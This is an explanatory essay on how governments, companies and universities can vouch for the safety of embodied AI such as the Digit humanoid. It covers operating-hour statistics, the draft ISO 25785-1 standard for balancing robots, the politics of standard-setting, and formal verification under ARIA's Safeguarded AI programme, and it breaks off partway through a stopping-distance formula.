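# How governments, companies and universities can jointly vouch for embodied AI

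## Embodied AI, value alignment and what counts as a guarantee

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses, decides and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. Such machines already carry bins in warehouses and passengers through cities, and some makers hope to bring them into hospitals, shops and homes. A chatbot does most of its harm when someone acts on its answer, but a robot can injure a person directly. People who live or work beside a robot therefore have reason to want more than the maker's assurance that it is safe, but it is hard to find someone whose assurance would be more reliable.

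Value alignment is the match between what a machine does and what the people it affects want, need and may rightly demand. Safety is only part of this. For example, a robot that has never hit anyone could still be unsuitable for a bedroom.

### From an instruction to a movement

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) places these systems where two older technologies overlap. Classical robots, such as the arms that weld car bodies, have a body but very little autonomy, because they repeat a path set by an engineer. Purely virtual agents, such as software that answers customers' letters, have some autonomy but no body. The border of the new category is blurry, and Perlo and colleagues concede that the term is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from traditional robotics. The distinction still matters to anyone who has to vouch for a machine. An engineer can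 list every position a welding arm will pass through and put a fence round them, but nobody can list the positions in advance for a robot that works out on the spot how to pick up an unfamiliar object.

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in words into movements. The technique comes from large language models, which continue a text one token at a time. A token is a fragment of a word that the software handles as a number. Perlo and colleagues describe robot control with vision-language-action models as next-token prediction over a mixed sequence of images and words.

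Suppose a robot is told to hand over the blue cup. Software divides the latest camera image into small patches and converts each patch, and each fragment of the sentence, into a list of numbers. From these numbers, the model computes the most likely next movement. It has learned which movements tend to follow which scenes and words by training on recordings of robots doing similar jobs, each paired with an instruction. In one common design, the model outputs a string of tokens, each standing for a small step, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left or closing the fingers a little. Other designs produce the numbers for the joints directly. An ordinary controller converts the output into motor currents, the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, typically several times a second.

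Whatever keeps the cup upright in that loop is stored in a huge table of numerical weights, not in a line of code that forbids tipping it, so an inspector cannot read it as he could read a speed limit in a conventional program. Because the system combines sight and language, an attacker might also arrange a scene or word a request so that the two together produce a dangerous movement. Perlo and colleagues warn that defences built for images alone or text alone may not protect against this.

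### Helping an old woman out of bed

One example, a robot helping an old woman out of bed in the morning, is enough to distinguish the things people might ask of embodied AI.

First, she needs physical safety. The robot must not crush her arm, drop her or fall on her. Factories usually protect people by keeping them at a distance from robots, but this robot has to hold her to do its job. It must push hard enough to support her and gently enough not to damage thin skin. If it walks on legs, it is probably also dynamically stable, meaning that it must keep controlling its balance and may fall if it loses power. A conventional emergency stop can therefore cause an accident. Digit 5, the newest humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms and repeatedly lifts loads of up to 22.7 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. It could not lift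 a grown woman, but it could injure one by falling on her.

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on the meaning of a situation. Perlo and colleagues use the textbook example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. In the bedroom, the woman may have a drip in her left arm or a new hip, or she may be wearing socks on a polished floor. The robot could keep every force within its limits and still pull out the needle. A nurse sees immediately what matters in such a room, but researchers have to test scene by scene whether a robot's model identifies it.

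The robot should also respect her wishes, protect her privacy and treat her fairly. She may not want to get up, or she may want her daughter to help her instead, or want the door shut first. The robot needs cameras to find her, and unlike a fixed camera, it can follow her from room to room. Perlo and colleagues point out that such robots can infer people's physical preferences and feed them into the training of future models without informed consent. A robot that works well for most people but badly for those whose speech is slurred by a stroke treats them unfairly, even if it never injures them.

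Respect of this kind is the hardest of these demands to specify. For physical safety, an engineer can set limits on force and speed, and a sensor can check them. Semantic safety can't be measured in units, but people who look at the tilted table mostly agree about it. There may be no right answer about the woman's wishes for outsiders to agree on, because the answer depends on her and may change tomorrow. Other people also have a say. Her doctor has told her to walk every morning, and the daughter who pays for the robot wants her up by nine. Fairness is difficult in a different way because it depends on how the robot treats many people, so it can't be judged by watching the robot in one bedroom.

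A designer can specify a procedure for the robot: it asks before it touches the woman it is helping, a named person decides when she cannot, and the camera stores nothing. This is better than having the robot simply obey her, which is a good rule until she says "let go" when she is halfway up, or says no because a fever has confused her. Rules like these can be checked, but they don't ensure that the named person decides well, which depends on that person rather than on the robot.

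### What a guarantee rests on

A guarantee is a claim about how a machine will behave under stated conditions, backed by evidence and by someone who answers for it. Much of what the industry says about safety falls short of this. A robot maker quoted in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* said of safe work near people, before its robot was on the market, "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." This may well be true, but the remark includes no conditions and no evidence that anyone could check.

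The conditions make up the operational design domain, meaning the places, tasks and circumstances in which a system is meant to work and for which its maker claims safety. *Built for the Real World*, from Agility Robotics, recounts that the company's engineers had to begin by asking for what, where and for whom the robot should be safe. They chose factories and warehouses, where they could make and check assumptions about the people and the spaces. According to the paper, grocery stores and homes will require much stronger technology and evidence.

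Proof is one kind of evidence, and it always depends on assumptions. Suppose a wheeled robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking, so it will stop before reaching a person it detects more than 0.45 metres away. This can be proved without testing for every approach from every angle, but only if the person stands still. The robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.1 metres. The proof also no longer applies if oil on the floor weakens the braking or the camera misses the person.

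Researchers have far more powerful versions of this argument. One combines a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays positive while the robot is in a safe state, with a controller proven never to choose a movement that would push that value below zero. Such methods can handle physics because equations describe it, but no comparable equation describes whether the woman would like to be left alone.

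By contrast, statistics from tests or ordinary operation describe the actual machine, with its worn joints and dirty lens, and they reveal problems that nobody thought to cover in the assumptions. However, they apply only to the hours and conditions in which they were collected.

An outsider can also audit the company's processes instead of the robot, asking how the company searches for hazards, who approves changes, and what happens after a complaint. This evidence is indirect, because a careful company can still build a bad robot. But it can remain useful after a software update, since the company's habits stay roughly the same. Audits of single installations are narrower. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes on-site checks of Digit for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards, and Agility Robotics' *The Latest From Agility* places the inspection at an online retailer's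 fulfilment site. Such an inspection can find a loose guard or a pinch point, but it covers only one site on the day of the visit.

Engineers who must argue that a whole system is safe usually need several kinds of evidence. They combine it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They might use a proof for the braking, test results for the detection of people, and an audit for the handling of updates. They must also explain why the evidence as a whole supports the claim. Critics should examine that explanation first, because there can be gaps between pieces of evidence that are each sound.

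### From evidence to obligation

Evidence binds no one until some arrangement makes a person or company answerable for it. The mildest such arrangement is a consensus standard, a technical document agreed by experts in a standards body, which is voluntary unless a law, regulator or buyer requires it. The standard settles in advance what counts as evidence, so a maker cannot devise a flattering test afterwards. Once a buyer writes the standard into a contract, a maker that fails to meet it is in breach. Many of the standards needed for humanoids do not exist yet. Agility Robotics says that many of those that will govern its robots are still being written, with its own staff among the writers.

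In certification, a named party vouches for the evidence. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets legal or technical requirements. In the European Union, makers can often carry out this assessment themselves. Where the law requires an outside check, a notified body does it, which is an organisation designated by a member state. The CE mark, which Agility expects Digit 5 to carry, shows that a product has been through this procedure. By applying the mark, the maker takes responsibility for the claim that the product meets EU rules.

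A licence goes further, because a machine may not operate without enough evidence to support granting one. The authority that grants the licence can attach conditions or revoke it. The public therefore does not have to show that a machine is dangerous before anybody acts. Licensing also makes the authority partly answerable for the machines it approves, which may explain why authorities can be slow to approve them.

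All of these rely on evidence gathered before the machine went to work, which becomes outdated over time. The remedy is to monitor machines after deployment. Agility Robotics lists this as one of two principles for using AI in safety functions, with checks for underperforming models, conditions that nobody foresaw during development, and drift. It is prudent for a company to monitor its own robots, and it becomes an obligation when an outsider is entitled to the data and can order the robots to stop.

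Liability requires nothing beforehand but makes someone pay after harm has occurred, which gives makers a reason to collect evidence themselves. It works badly when nobody can establish the cause. In an example from Perlo and colleagues, a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ by mistake, and the hospital, the manufacturer and the supplier of the model could each blame the others. Liability also works badly when the party at fault has no money. Agility took in about $1.8 million in 2025 and made an operating loss of $140 million, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company has raised a good deal of capital since, but someone who wins a case against a young robot maker can collect only from the money it has left when the case ends.

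Insurance addresses that weakness. The insurer promises to pay, so it has a reason to examine the evidence. It may charge more when there is little evidence, or cover the robot only if there is a barrier around it. But insurers price losses that people can claim in money, such as a broken hip. It is much less clear what a woman could claim if a machine got her out of bed against her will every morning for a year.

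### What companies, universities and regulators each lack

The company that makes a robot knows the most about it, because it has the design, the training data and the logs. It can also correct a fault or halt a whole fleet faster than anyone else. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports that Agility's fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents, which is very nearly the figure an outsider would most like to see. Far less is public. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), which is investment commentary and not a neutral source, notes that nobody publishes the hours per robot, the uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. Even the number of robots in use is uncertain. The parts maker Schaeffler has twice said that three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides give eight. There may be an innocent explanation, such as different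 dates or ways of counting, but an outsider cannot tell from the published figures.

Companies accused of being judges in their own case can reply that safety is good business. Agility Robotics argues that each level of proven safety opens a larger market, and that the firms moving fastest today will not be the ones that win those markets. This is plausible over ten years, but less reassuring about a firm that needs an order by the end of the quarter. Agility itself complains of rivals whose robots bump into people in demonstrations, and those rivals presumably face the same long-run incentive to be safe.

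Universities supply methods, from control barrier functions to the design of fair tests, and their researchers can publish a bad result without losing a sale. But universities rarely have fleets or access to anyone's logs, and they cannot keep a machine off the market. An academic setting also does not produce safe machines by itself. Agility began as a small research team, and the company says safety was far from a priority then because the team built robots only for its own use.

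A regulator can demand records, refuse entry to a market and order a recall. In a democracy it also has a mandate, which engineers and professors lack, to settle contested questions such as how much of her privacy the woman in the bed may sign away in exchange for help. But it usually gets involved late, sees only what the law entitles it to see, and has no authority beyond the border. The rules it administers may also be inadequate. Perlo and colleagues judge existing policies on industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient for embodied AI.

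Suppose each tries to vouch for the bedroom robot alone. The manufacturer can state the maximum force the arms will exert, but customers have only its word that it tested the arms honestly, and it has no standing to decide whether recording in bedrooms is acceptable. A university laboratory can show that the robot did well in thirty bedrooms, but it cannot promise anything about the software that ships next spring. A ministry can issue a licence, but it relies on the manufacturer's figures and may have nobody who can tell whether the test was hard. The care home matters too, because it controls part of the operational design domain, including whether there are rugs on the floor and whether the night staff know how to stop the robot.

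### How much 65,000 hours can show

Agility's Digit robots can illustrate how useful operating statistics are. Claims Journal reports nine customer facilities and a company figure of more than 65,000 operating hours for earlier Digit models. Suppose, as the most favourable case, that no Digit failed in a way that could have hurt someone during those hours.

If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The usual 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. After 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the bound is one dangerous failure per 21,700 hours.

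For a worker who spends 2,000 hours a year beside a single robot, that rate would mean one dangerous failure in about eleven years. For a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day, it would mean one roughly every two days. Digit's clean record is too short to rule out a rate this high, though it does not suggest that the true rate is close to it.

If a buyer asked for evidence of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the robots would have to run for 3 million hours without one, about 46 times the present record. The same 500 robots, working 20 hours a day each, would accumulate 10,000 hours a day and finish in 300 days. This assumption is generous but plausible, since techAU gives 20 hours as Digit 5's possible working day. But Agility has built only about ten Digit 5 robots, according to Nexithon Technologies, and ten robots would need 41 years. A single dangerous failure along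 the way would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and the 500 robots would have to run for about 474 days instead of 300.

Agility already uses simulators to develop Digit's whole-body control, as NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes. A data centre can run millions of simulated hours in very little time, but the bound then applies to a simulated robot in a simulated warehouse. Robotics researchers call the difference between such models and the world the reality gap, and running 3 million simulated hours doesn't measure it.

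The calculation also holds only if the recorded hours are representative of future hours, with the same machine in the same conditions. The 65,000 hours don't fully meet this condition because they combine several models of the robot. A software update is a bigger problem because, strictly, the count for the new version starts at zero. With conventional software, engineers can often justify counting some of the earlier hours by showing that a change affects only one function. This is harder with a learned model because retraining can change many of its weights at once, so a version that grips boxes better may also do something new when it encounters a ladder.

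One reasonable answer is to keep safety out of the learned model altogether. Digit has a separate onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. If engineers leave that controller and its sensors unchanged, evidence about it should remain valid however often they update the software above it. This argument works well for a robot in a cage. It is weaker for Digit 5, which has to detect bystanders to protect them and, Claims Journal reports, uses AI algorithms and new sensors to detect them. The makers will surely want to improve the detector whenever it misses somebody, and each time they do, they change the part whose record they would most like to keep.

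Removing the physical barriers around a robot weakens any inference from its past safety record more than an update does. Every Digit that Agility has deployed so far works behind such barriers. An injury requires the robot to fail while somebody is within reach, and the barriers keep the chance of anybody being within reach close to zero, however often the robot fails. A robot that falls over in its cell loses an hour's work, and the fall might never be listed as a dangerous failure. In a shared aisle, the same fall would bring down a machine weighing well over a hundred kilograms where people walk. A clean record from the cell may therefore be due to the barriers rather than the robot's reliability.

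Some of the evidence from fenced robots does carry over. Motors wear out at much the same rate with or without a plexiglass wall, so thousands of hours of use are some evidence of a joint's durability. But on an open floor the robot must first recognise that the thing ahead is a person and not, in the example McKinsey quotes, a stone pillar, and then respond safely. The fenced robots never had to rely on either ability to protect a passer-by. Operating hours in customers' buildings only start to count as evidence of those abilities when the barriers come down, and Agility does not expect to give even its early customers a Digit 5 before 2027.

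## An international safety standard for robots that balance

Once the barriers around a robot are removed, people need some other protection. For most industrial robots the last resort is the emergency stop, but using it on a balancing robot may make the robot more dangerous. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, is therefore writing a separate safety standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1. The standard is unfinished, and makers of humanoids can expect no other international standard that deals directly with falling over.

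### What happens when the power goes

Pressing the red button on a welding arm cuts its power and stops it. Aaron Prather, who leads a study group on humanoids at the engineers' association IEEE, explains in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that this doesn't really work with a humanoid. It will probably topple, which may be worse than letting it walk on. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem either, since a robot that froze in mid-stride would fall, as a person would. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in the group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, that engineers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

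The average humanoid is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller. A uniform rod of that size, toppling about its feet, is a rough model of a falling robot. Its centre of mass drops about 0.8 metres, which releases mgh ≈ 530 joules, and its top hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 6.9 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour). From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes a little over a second, so someone bent over a box has little chance to move. A real robot would buckle as it fell, which would change these figures. The same model gives about 1,150 joules for Agility's Digit 5, which is taller and almost twice as heavy as the average. In March 2025, an earlier Digit that had been moving boxes at a trade fair suddenly collapsed face down on the concrete, along with its load, t3n reports.

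A balancing robot therefore has to do something to become safe, and this takes time. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, suggests that Digit might put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. Prather and Keller sketch a scale for such behaviour:

| Level | What the robot does after a fault or emergency stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | Loses all power at once |
| 1 | Brakes its joints to absorb energy |
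| 2 | Curls up, wherever it is |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state; a stronger version keeps reserve power in the joints for this |
| 4 | Always moves so that a power failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

Level 4 would be very hard to reach in a busy warehouse, because a robot carrying a box down an aisle with people on both sides may have no safe direction to fall.

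Falls also fit badly into functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective devices such as emergency stops and the sensors that trigger them. For the most serious risks, ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Ten Digit 5 robots would have to work for decades to demonstrate that rate. Engineers normally meet the requirement instead by combining the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors and by duplicating parts so that a single failure does no harm.

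Prather and Keller object that this arithmetic doesn't describe balance well. A robot may trip over a strap while every component works, and whether it recovers depends on its load, its speed and where its feet were. A success rate under stated conditions is more informative than the number of failures per hour. The car industry already has a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without any malfunction, and Prather and Keller think robotics needs a similar approach.

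### A gap between three standards

Three existing standards come close to covering a humanoid at work. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that balance. ISO 13482 covers service robots, but not in industry. The proposal for ISO 25785-1 identified this gap. MTA, the British manufacturing technologies association, circulated the proposal for comment by 12 April 2025.

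Newer editions do not close the gap. In February 2025, ISO replaced the first part of ISO 10218, but the new edition still excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025). The published edition of ISO 13482, from 2014, refers readers to wheelchair tests for stability. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached a final draft but had not been published by June 2026. The American standard ANSI/RIA R15.08-1 includes legged robots, but Prather and Keller point out that it considers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out.

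ISO approved the new project in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's report on a talk by Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at A3, the American trade association for automation. By February 2026, the working group writing the text had more than 120 experts from 17 countries and had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul.

These experts debate wording for several days at a time, and smaller groups redraft between meetings, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a participating company. Their text becomes a committee draft, which ISO's robotics committee studies until its members reach consensus. National bodies then vote on a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of those voting (ISO, 2026). A final draft must meet the same threshold, so the experts don't decide the outcome by themselves.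 In Britain, for example, a national robotics committee considers comments before settling the country's response.

In June 2026, ISO's page for the project, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, listed it at stage 30.20, meaning that consultation on the committee draft had begun and both national votes were still to come. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, 36 months after approval, which she calls fast for a standard. European standards bodies have begun work on adopting it, according to DIN, the German member of ISO. Adoption could later give the standard legal weight in Europe.

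### What a maker could claim by meeting it

The standard will apply to robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It will cover a humanoid stacking boxes in a closed warehouse, but not the same robot filling supermarket shelves among shoppers. Robots whose speed and direction are controlled entirely by an operator are also excluded. ISO also leaves out hazards from severe conditions, such as those in freezers, and from loads such as acids or molten metal.

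The standard also excludes homes, so it would not cover a robot that helps an old woman out of bed. Prather and Keller mention this task as something beyond the present standard for collaborative robots. ISO 10218-1 excludes lifting people, and so does the working draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is to contain rules common to industrial and service robots. ISO 13482 remains the most relevant candidate, but its 2014 edition was not written for robots that might fall on the person they are helping.

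If ISO publishes the new standard in 2028, a maker that meets it could claim that its robot satisfies agreed requirements for the significant hazards of industrial use, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker could not claim that a particular warehouse is safe, because that depends on the layout, the task and the other machines. ISO plans to cover the integration of robots into workplaces separately, in a Part 2.

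A maker can pay an independent laboratory to check its products against ISO standards, since ISO does not certify products. Mantis Robotics (2026), for example, announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its robot arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with every safety function at performance level d. Buyers can find out what those standards require and who did the checking. But a certificate for an arm with a five-kilogram payload is not evidence about a walking robot's balance, although the company presents it as a foundation for safe humanoids "everywhere".

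If such a claim proves false, the laboratory can withdraw its certificate, but ISO cannot fine the maker or recall the robot. Franklin argues that the market makes standards binding in practice. This works only if buyers or regulators demand certification, and it does little to protect a worker whose employer chose the cheapest robot.

The abstract that ISO has published for the draft does not mention learned behaviour. Since the standard is to deal with all significant hazards, it should cover falls caused by a learned controller as well as those caused by a loose bolt. A tester can inspect a bolt but needs a different method for a learned controller, and it is unclear whether the standard will contain one. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) says the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has a similar weakness, because it still mainly addresses pre-programmed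 robots.

ISO is addressing part of the problem in a separate committee draft, which sets requirements for the quality, security and privacy of the datasets used to train humanoids. Good records of the training data would help an investigator work out why a robot failed, but would not show how it behaves on a wet floor. A robot could also pass every balance test and still lack semantic safety.

### How to measure balance

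Prather and Keller's group recommends classifying all robots by their physical abilities, behaviour and use instead of defining "humanoid". A narrow definition would leave out machines with the same hazards, and a broad one would include anything with a vaguely human feature. ISO has taken a similar approach, so its standard would cover Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot as well as the humanoid Atlas.

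One of the group's sample scales rates how much of a robot's control is learned. At level 2, a learned policy chooses the robot's actions, but conventional control produces the underlying movements. At level 4, all control is learned, and learning continues during operation. A standard could use this distinction to require more evidence when the learned part keeps the robot upright than when it only chooses which box to lift.

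The group considers stability the main obstacle to using humanoids near people. It found no published standard that includes a measure of how well these robots balance, and no test methods specifically for humanoids. It suggests testing robots by pushing them while they stand, walking them over slopes and obstacles, loading them unevenly and deliberately making them fall.

One candidate measure is the capture point, the place where a robot must put its foot to come to rest after a disturbance. In a simple model, a robot stands over one foot with its centre of mass at height z, and a shove gives it a speed v. The capture point is then v√(z/g) away. If z is 0.8 metres and v is 0.5 metres per second, the distance is 14 centimetres. But the robot keeps tipping while it moves its other foot, so the distance grows by a factor of e^(t√(g/z)) over a step lasting t seconds. If the step takes 0.3 seconds,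 the foot has to land 41 centimetres away. An engineer can estimate how hard a shove the robot can withstand by comparing that distance with the longest step it can take in that time.

The formula assumes firm, empty ground at the capture point. If a colleague's foot is there, the robot may have to choose between stepping on it and falling, and a measure of stability is not enough to decide which it should do. There are also far more combinations of floor, load and disturbance than anyone can test. Prather and Keller admit that nobody has explicitly proved that a robot which does well on set tests will do well at work. They therefore want two kinds of evidence: tests showing that the robot can do a task safely, and constraints in its controller that keep it within those abilities on the job.

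The findings on human-robot interaction are less well supported. They come from fifty survey responses and twelve interviews with people in the United States who were not engineers. Most respondents thought that a human appearance leads people to overestimate a robot's abilities, so they may take less care around it. Yet many interviewees wanted robots that had expressive faces and could recognise emotions. Designers who meet that demand may therefore make a robot seem more capable than it is. The sample is too small to show how common either reaction is, but a laboratory could test whether people stand closer to a robot with a face. The group discussed privacy only briefly.

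The group proposes that ASTM International, a standards body known for its test procedures, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. In a push test, ASTM would specify how to push the robot, IEEE which quantity to record and ISO what result counts as safe. Prather works for ASTM, so he has a professional interest in this arrangement, but the split is sensible. ISO cannot set a useful threshold until the test is defined, so if the test methods come late, ISO's working group will have to write its own or settle for vaguer requirements. The group wants a joint body spanning the three organisations to prevent this.

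### From trial deployments to test methods

Good tests also depend on knowing how robots fail at work, and Singapore hopes to provide some of that knowledge. After a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives in July 2025, officials identified gaps in standards for data governance, AI reliability, workplace safety, interoperability and certification. In their white paper, ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore propose using Singapore's trial deployments as evidence for new test methods.

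Singapore has a precedent, although it concerned robots blocking one another rather than falling. In 2018, robots from different manufacturers obstructed each other in the corridors of Changi General Hospital because they had no common protocol. This led to shared coordination software, now called Open-RMF, and later to a Singapore standard, SS 713:2025, for the data that robots exchange with lifts and doors. Singapore also developed a site where suppliers can test their robots with lifts and doors before selling them to other hospitals.

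A test for falls could develop in much the same way. Suppose trials showed that humanoids often stumble on loose pallet straps. Engineers would record the strap's position, the type of floor, and the robot's speed and load. They would then recreate the obstacle in a laboratory and send several makes of robot over it many times. If other laboratories got similar results, an ASTM committee could publish the layout, procedure and scoring. ASTM already has a robotics committee, F45, and in June 2026 it launched F50, a committee for AI in manufacturing.

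Falls will probably be harder to study than blocked corridors because they may be rare, they embarrass the maker, and the maker usually holds the logs. A trial produces evidence everyone can use only if its contract requires the company to share failures as well as successes. The first talks between Singapore and ASTM will focus on datasets and data governance, so a stumbling test is some way off.

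ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also want certificates to apply to specific settings, such as a hospital ward, and want checks to continue after deployment. They claim that a system with 95% accuracy in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field, but they do not identify the robots or tasks behind these numbers. Their case for repeated checks doesn't depend on the exact size of the drop. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is too slow to keep up with software, so the standard itself would have to require new tests after significant updates.

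### Digit 5 and the missing standard

Agility describes Digit 5 as "cooperatively safe". Prather and Keller use "cooperation" to mean working alongside people on separate tasks, and "collaboration" to mean sharing tasks and tools with them. In those terms, Agility is claiming only that Digit 5 should be able to share a floor with people, not lift a crate together with a worker.

When Digit 5 detects someone nearby, it can walk around them, stop or sit down, according to techAU, and it uses lights and sounds to announce its next move. If the person gets too close, its separate safety controller triggers the protective response. Engineers can use speeds and stopping times to calculate the distance at which this should happen.

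Sitting down helps because a robot resting on a broad enough base no longer needs power to stay up, so an ordinary emergency stop should work again. The remaining danger comes before it is seated, when it has to detect the person, shift its weight and lower 129 kilograms to the floor, perhaps while holding a heavy box. If the battery fails halfway down, the result depends on whether the joints have backup power. If the sensors miss the person, the safety controller may not respond, however reliable its electronics are. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

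Agility plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. If ISO keeps to its timetable, the first customers will have had their robots for about a year before the standard appears. Until then, Agility will have to argue that its robots are safe using general rules for machinery and standards written for other robots. Prather and Keller accept that makers have to borrow from these for now, but they warn against picking out individual requirements. For instance, the contact limits for collaborative robots assume an arm on a stable base. A maker that adopted those limits for Digit's hands would still have to show what happens when the robot falls.

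Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1 and ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, a technical report for North America. A technical report normally gives guidance, so this one could strengthen Agility's argument without setting a pass mark.

Robots sold before the final standard is published may also be exempt from it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 does not apply to robots made before its publication. If ISO includes the same rule in the new standard, a Digit 5 built in 2027 would never have to meet it. A buyer's contract can require Agility to upgrade or take back any robot that falls short of the published text. That would also give Agility a reason to design for a strict standard, although it might equally give it a reason to argue for a lenient one.

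### Who sets the bar

The working group's leader, Federico Vicentini, is head of product safety at Boston Dynamics, and experts from Agility also take part. There is a good case for involving manufacturers, because companies that have watched their own robots fall know which failures come without warning and which tests are easy to cheat. Competitors can also check one another, since Boston Dynamics has no obvious reason to accept a test that only Agility's robot, Digit, can pass. People without this experience might write a standard that requires something no laboratory could measure.

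But competing companies also share an interest in a standard that all of them can meet without delaying their products. Their rivalry does not stop them from agreeing on a low standard, which would put the workers who share aisles with the robots most at risk.

Vicentini told t3n that the group wants to standardise only the goal and leave the solution to designers, and Novanta describes the same aim. This is a reasonable way to write rules for a young technology if the goal is specific. For example, the standard could set a maximum rate of missed people, in stated lighting and at stated distances, and let makers use any sensor they liked. A requirement to "detect people reliably" would let each maker decide what counts as reliable. According to Prather and Keller's report, current requirements for collaborative robots come nowhere near setting a target success rate for identifying people.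 Vicentini co-wrote the chapter that makes this criticism, so he is evidently aware of the problem. Whether the final text contains such numbers will be better evidence of the group's independence than its members' job titles.

There is little public evidence about the membership. Franklin gives the number of experts, 120, and the number of countries, but not the experts' employers. Novanta, which supplies components, describes the participants as manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts, and does not mention unions, warehouse workers or insurers. This suggests that those groups are not prominent, though they may be represented.

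The cost of taking part also favours companies. Three meetings on three continents within about eight months, each lasting several days, take a lot of time and travel, and employers usually pay for their own experts. Novanta says that taking part gives it an early view of market expectations and regulation, which is worth money to a supplier. Agility, which has raised $500 million, can treat the expense as part of product development, while a union would have to pay for it from its members' dues.

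Grants for independent experts would help, and so would a published list of members and their employers. The national votes are another check, although national committees may rely on some of the same companies for advice. Commenting on a proposal costs much less than attending meetings. BSI, the British standards body, published the original proposal online for comment, and a union that cannot send anyone to Seoul could use the same route to ask how many people a robot would be allowed to fail to detect.

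## Mathematical proof of safe behaviour and the Safeguarded AI programme

A standard can limit how often a robot may fail to detect someone, but a mathematical proof can rule out a dangerous movement in every situation its assumptions cover, including untested ones. Such a proof is the strongest kind of guarantee available for AI. Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million towards a programme to extend these proofs, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme was once meant to fund more applications that control physical systems, but it now focuses mainly on cybersecurity.

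### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. Producing that guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of what will happen if the system takes a given action. For a warehouse robot, it would cover the robot's mass, brakes and sensors, the floor, and the ways people move. It can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, and models that human experts have fully audited are much higher. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the model can list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities,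 and the proof then has to hold for every possibility on the list.

The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A rule such as "the robot is never moving when it touches a person" is easy to write once the model contains positions and speeds. "The robot never harms a person" is much harder to write, because it needs formal definitions of harm and of causing it.

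The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification within the model. It may produce a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Such a proof is hard to find and may be far too long for anyone to read, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. A regulator could therefore run that program without trusting the manufacturer or the AI that found the proof, and spend its time examining the specification and the assumptions.

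The proof shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Engineers in other fields rely on theory in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is limited because robots, unlike bridges, move around.

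### How far away a robot must begin to stop

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. In those 0.6 seconds, the person covers 0.96 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.25 metres while braking, since its average speed while braking is half its original speed. To stop before they meet, it must start reacting when they are at least 1.31 metres apart.

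This agrees with the robot-safety standard. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

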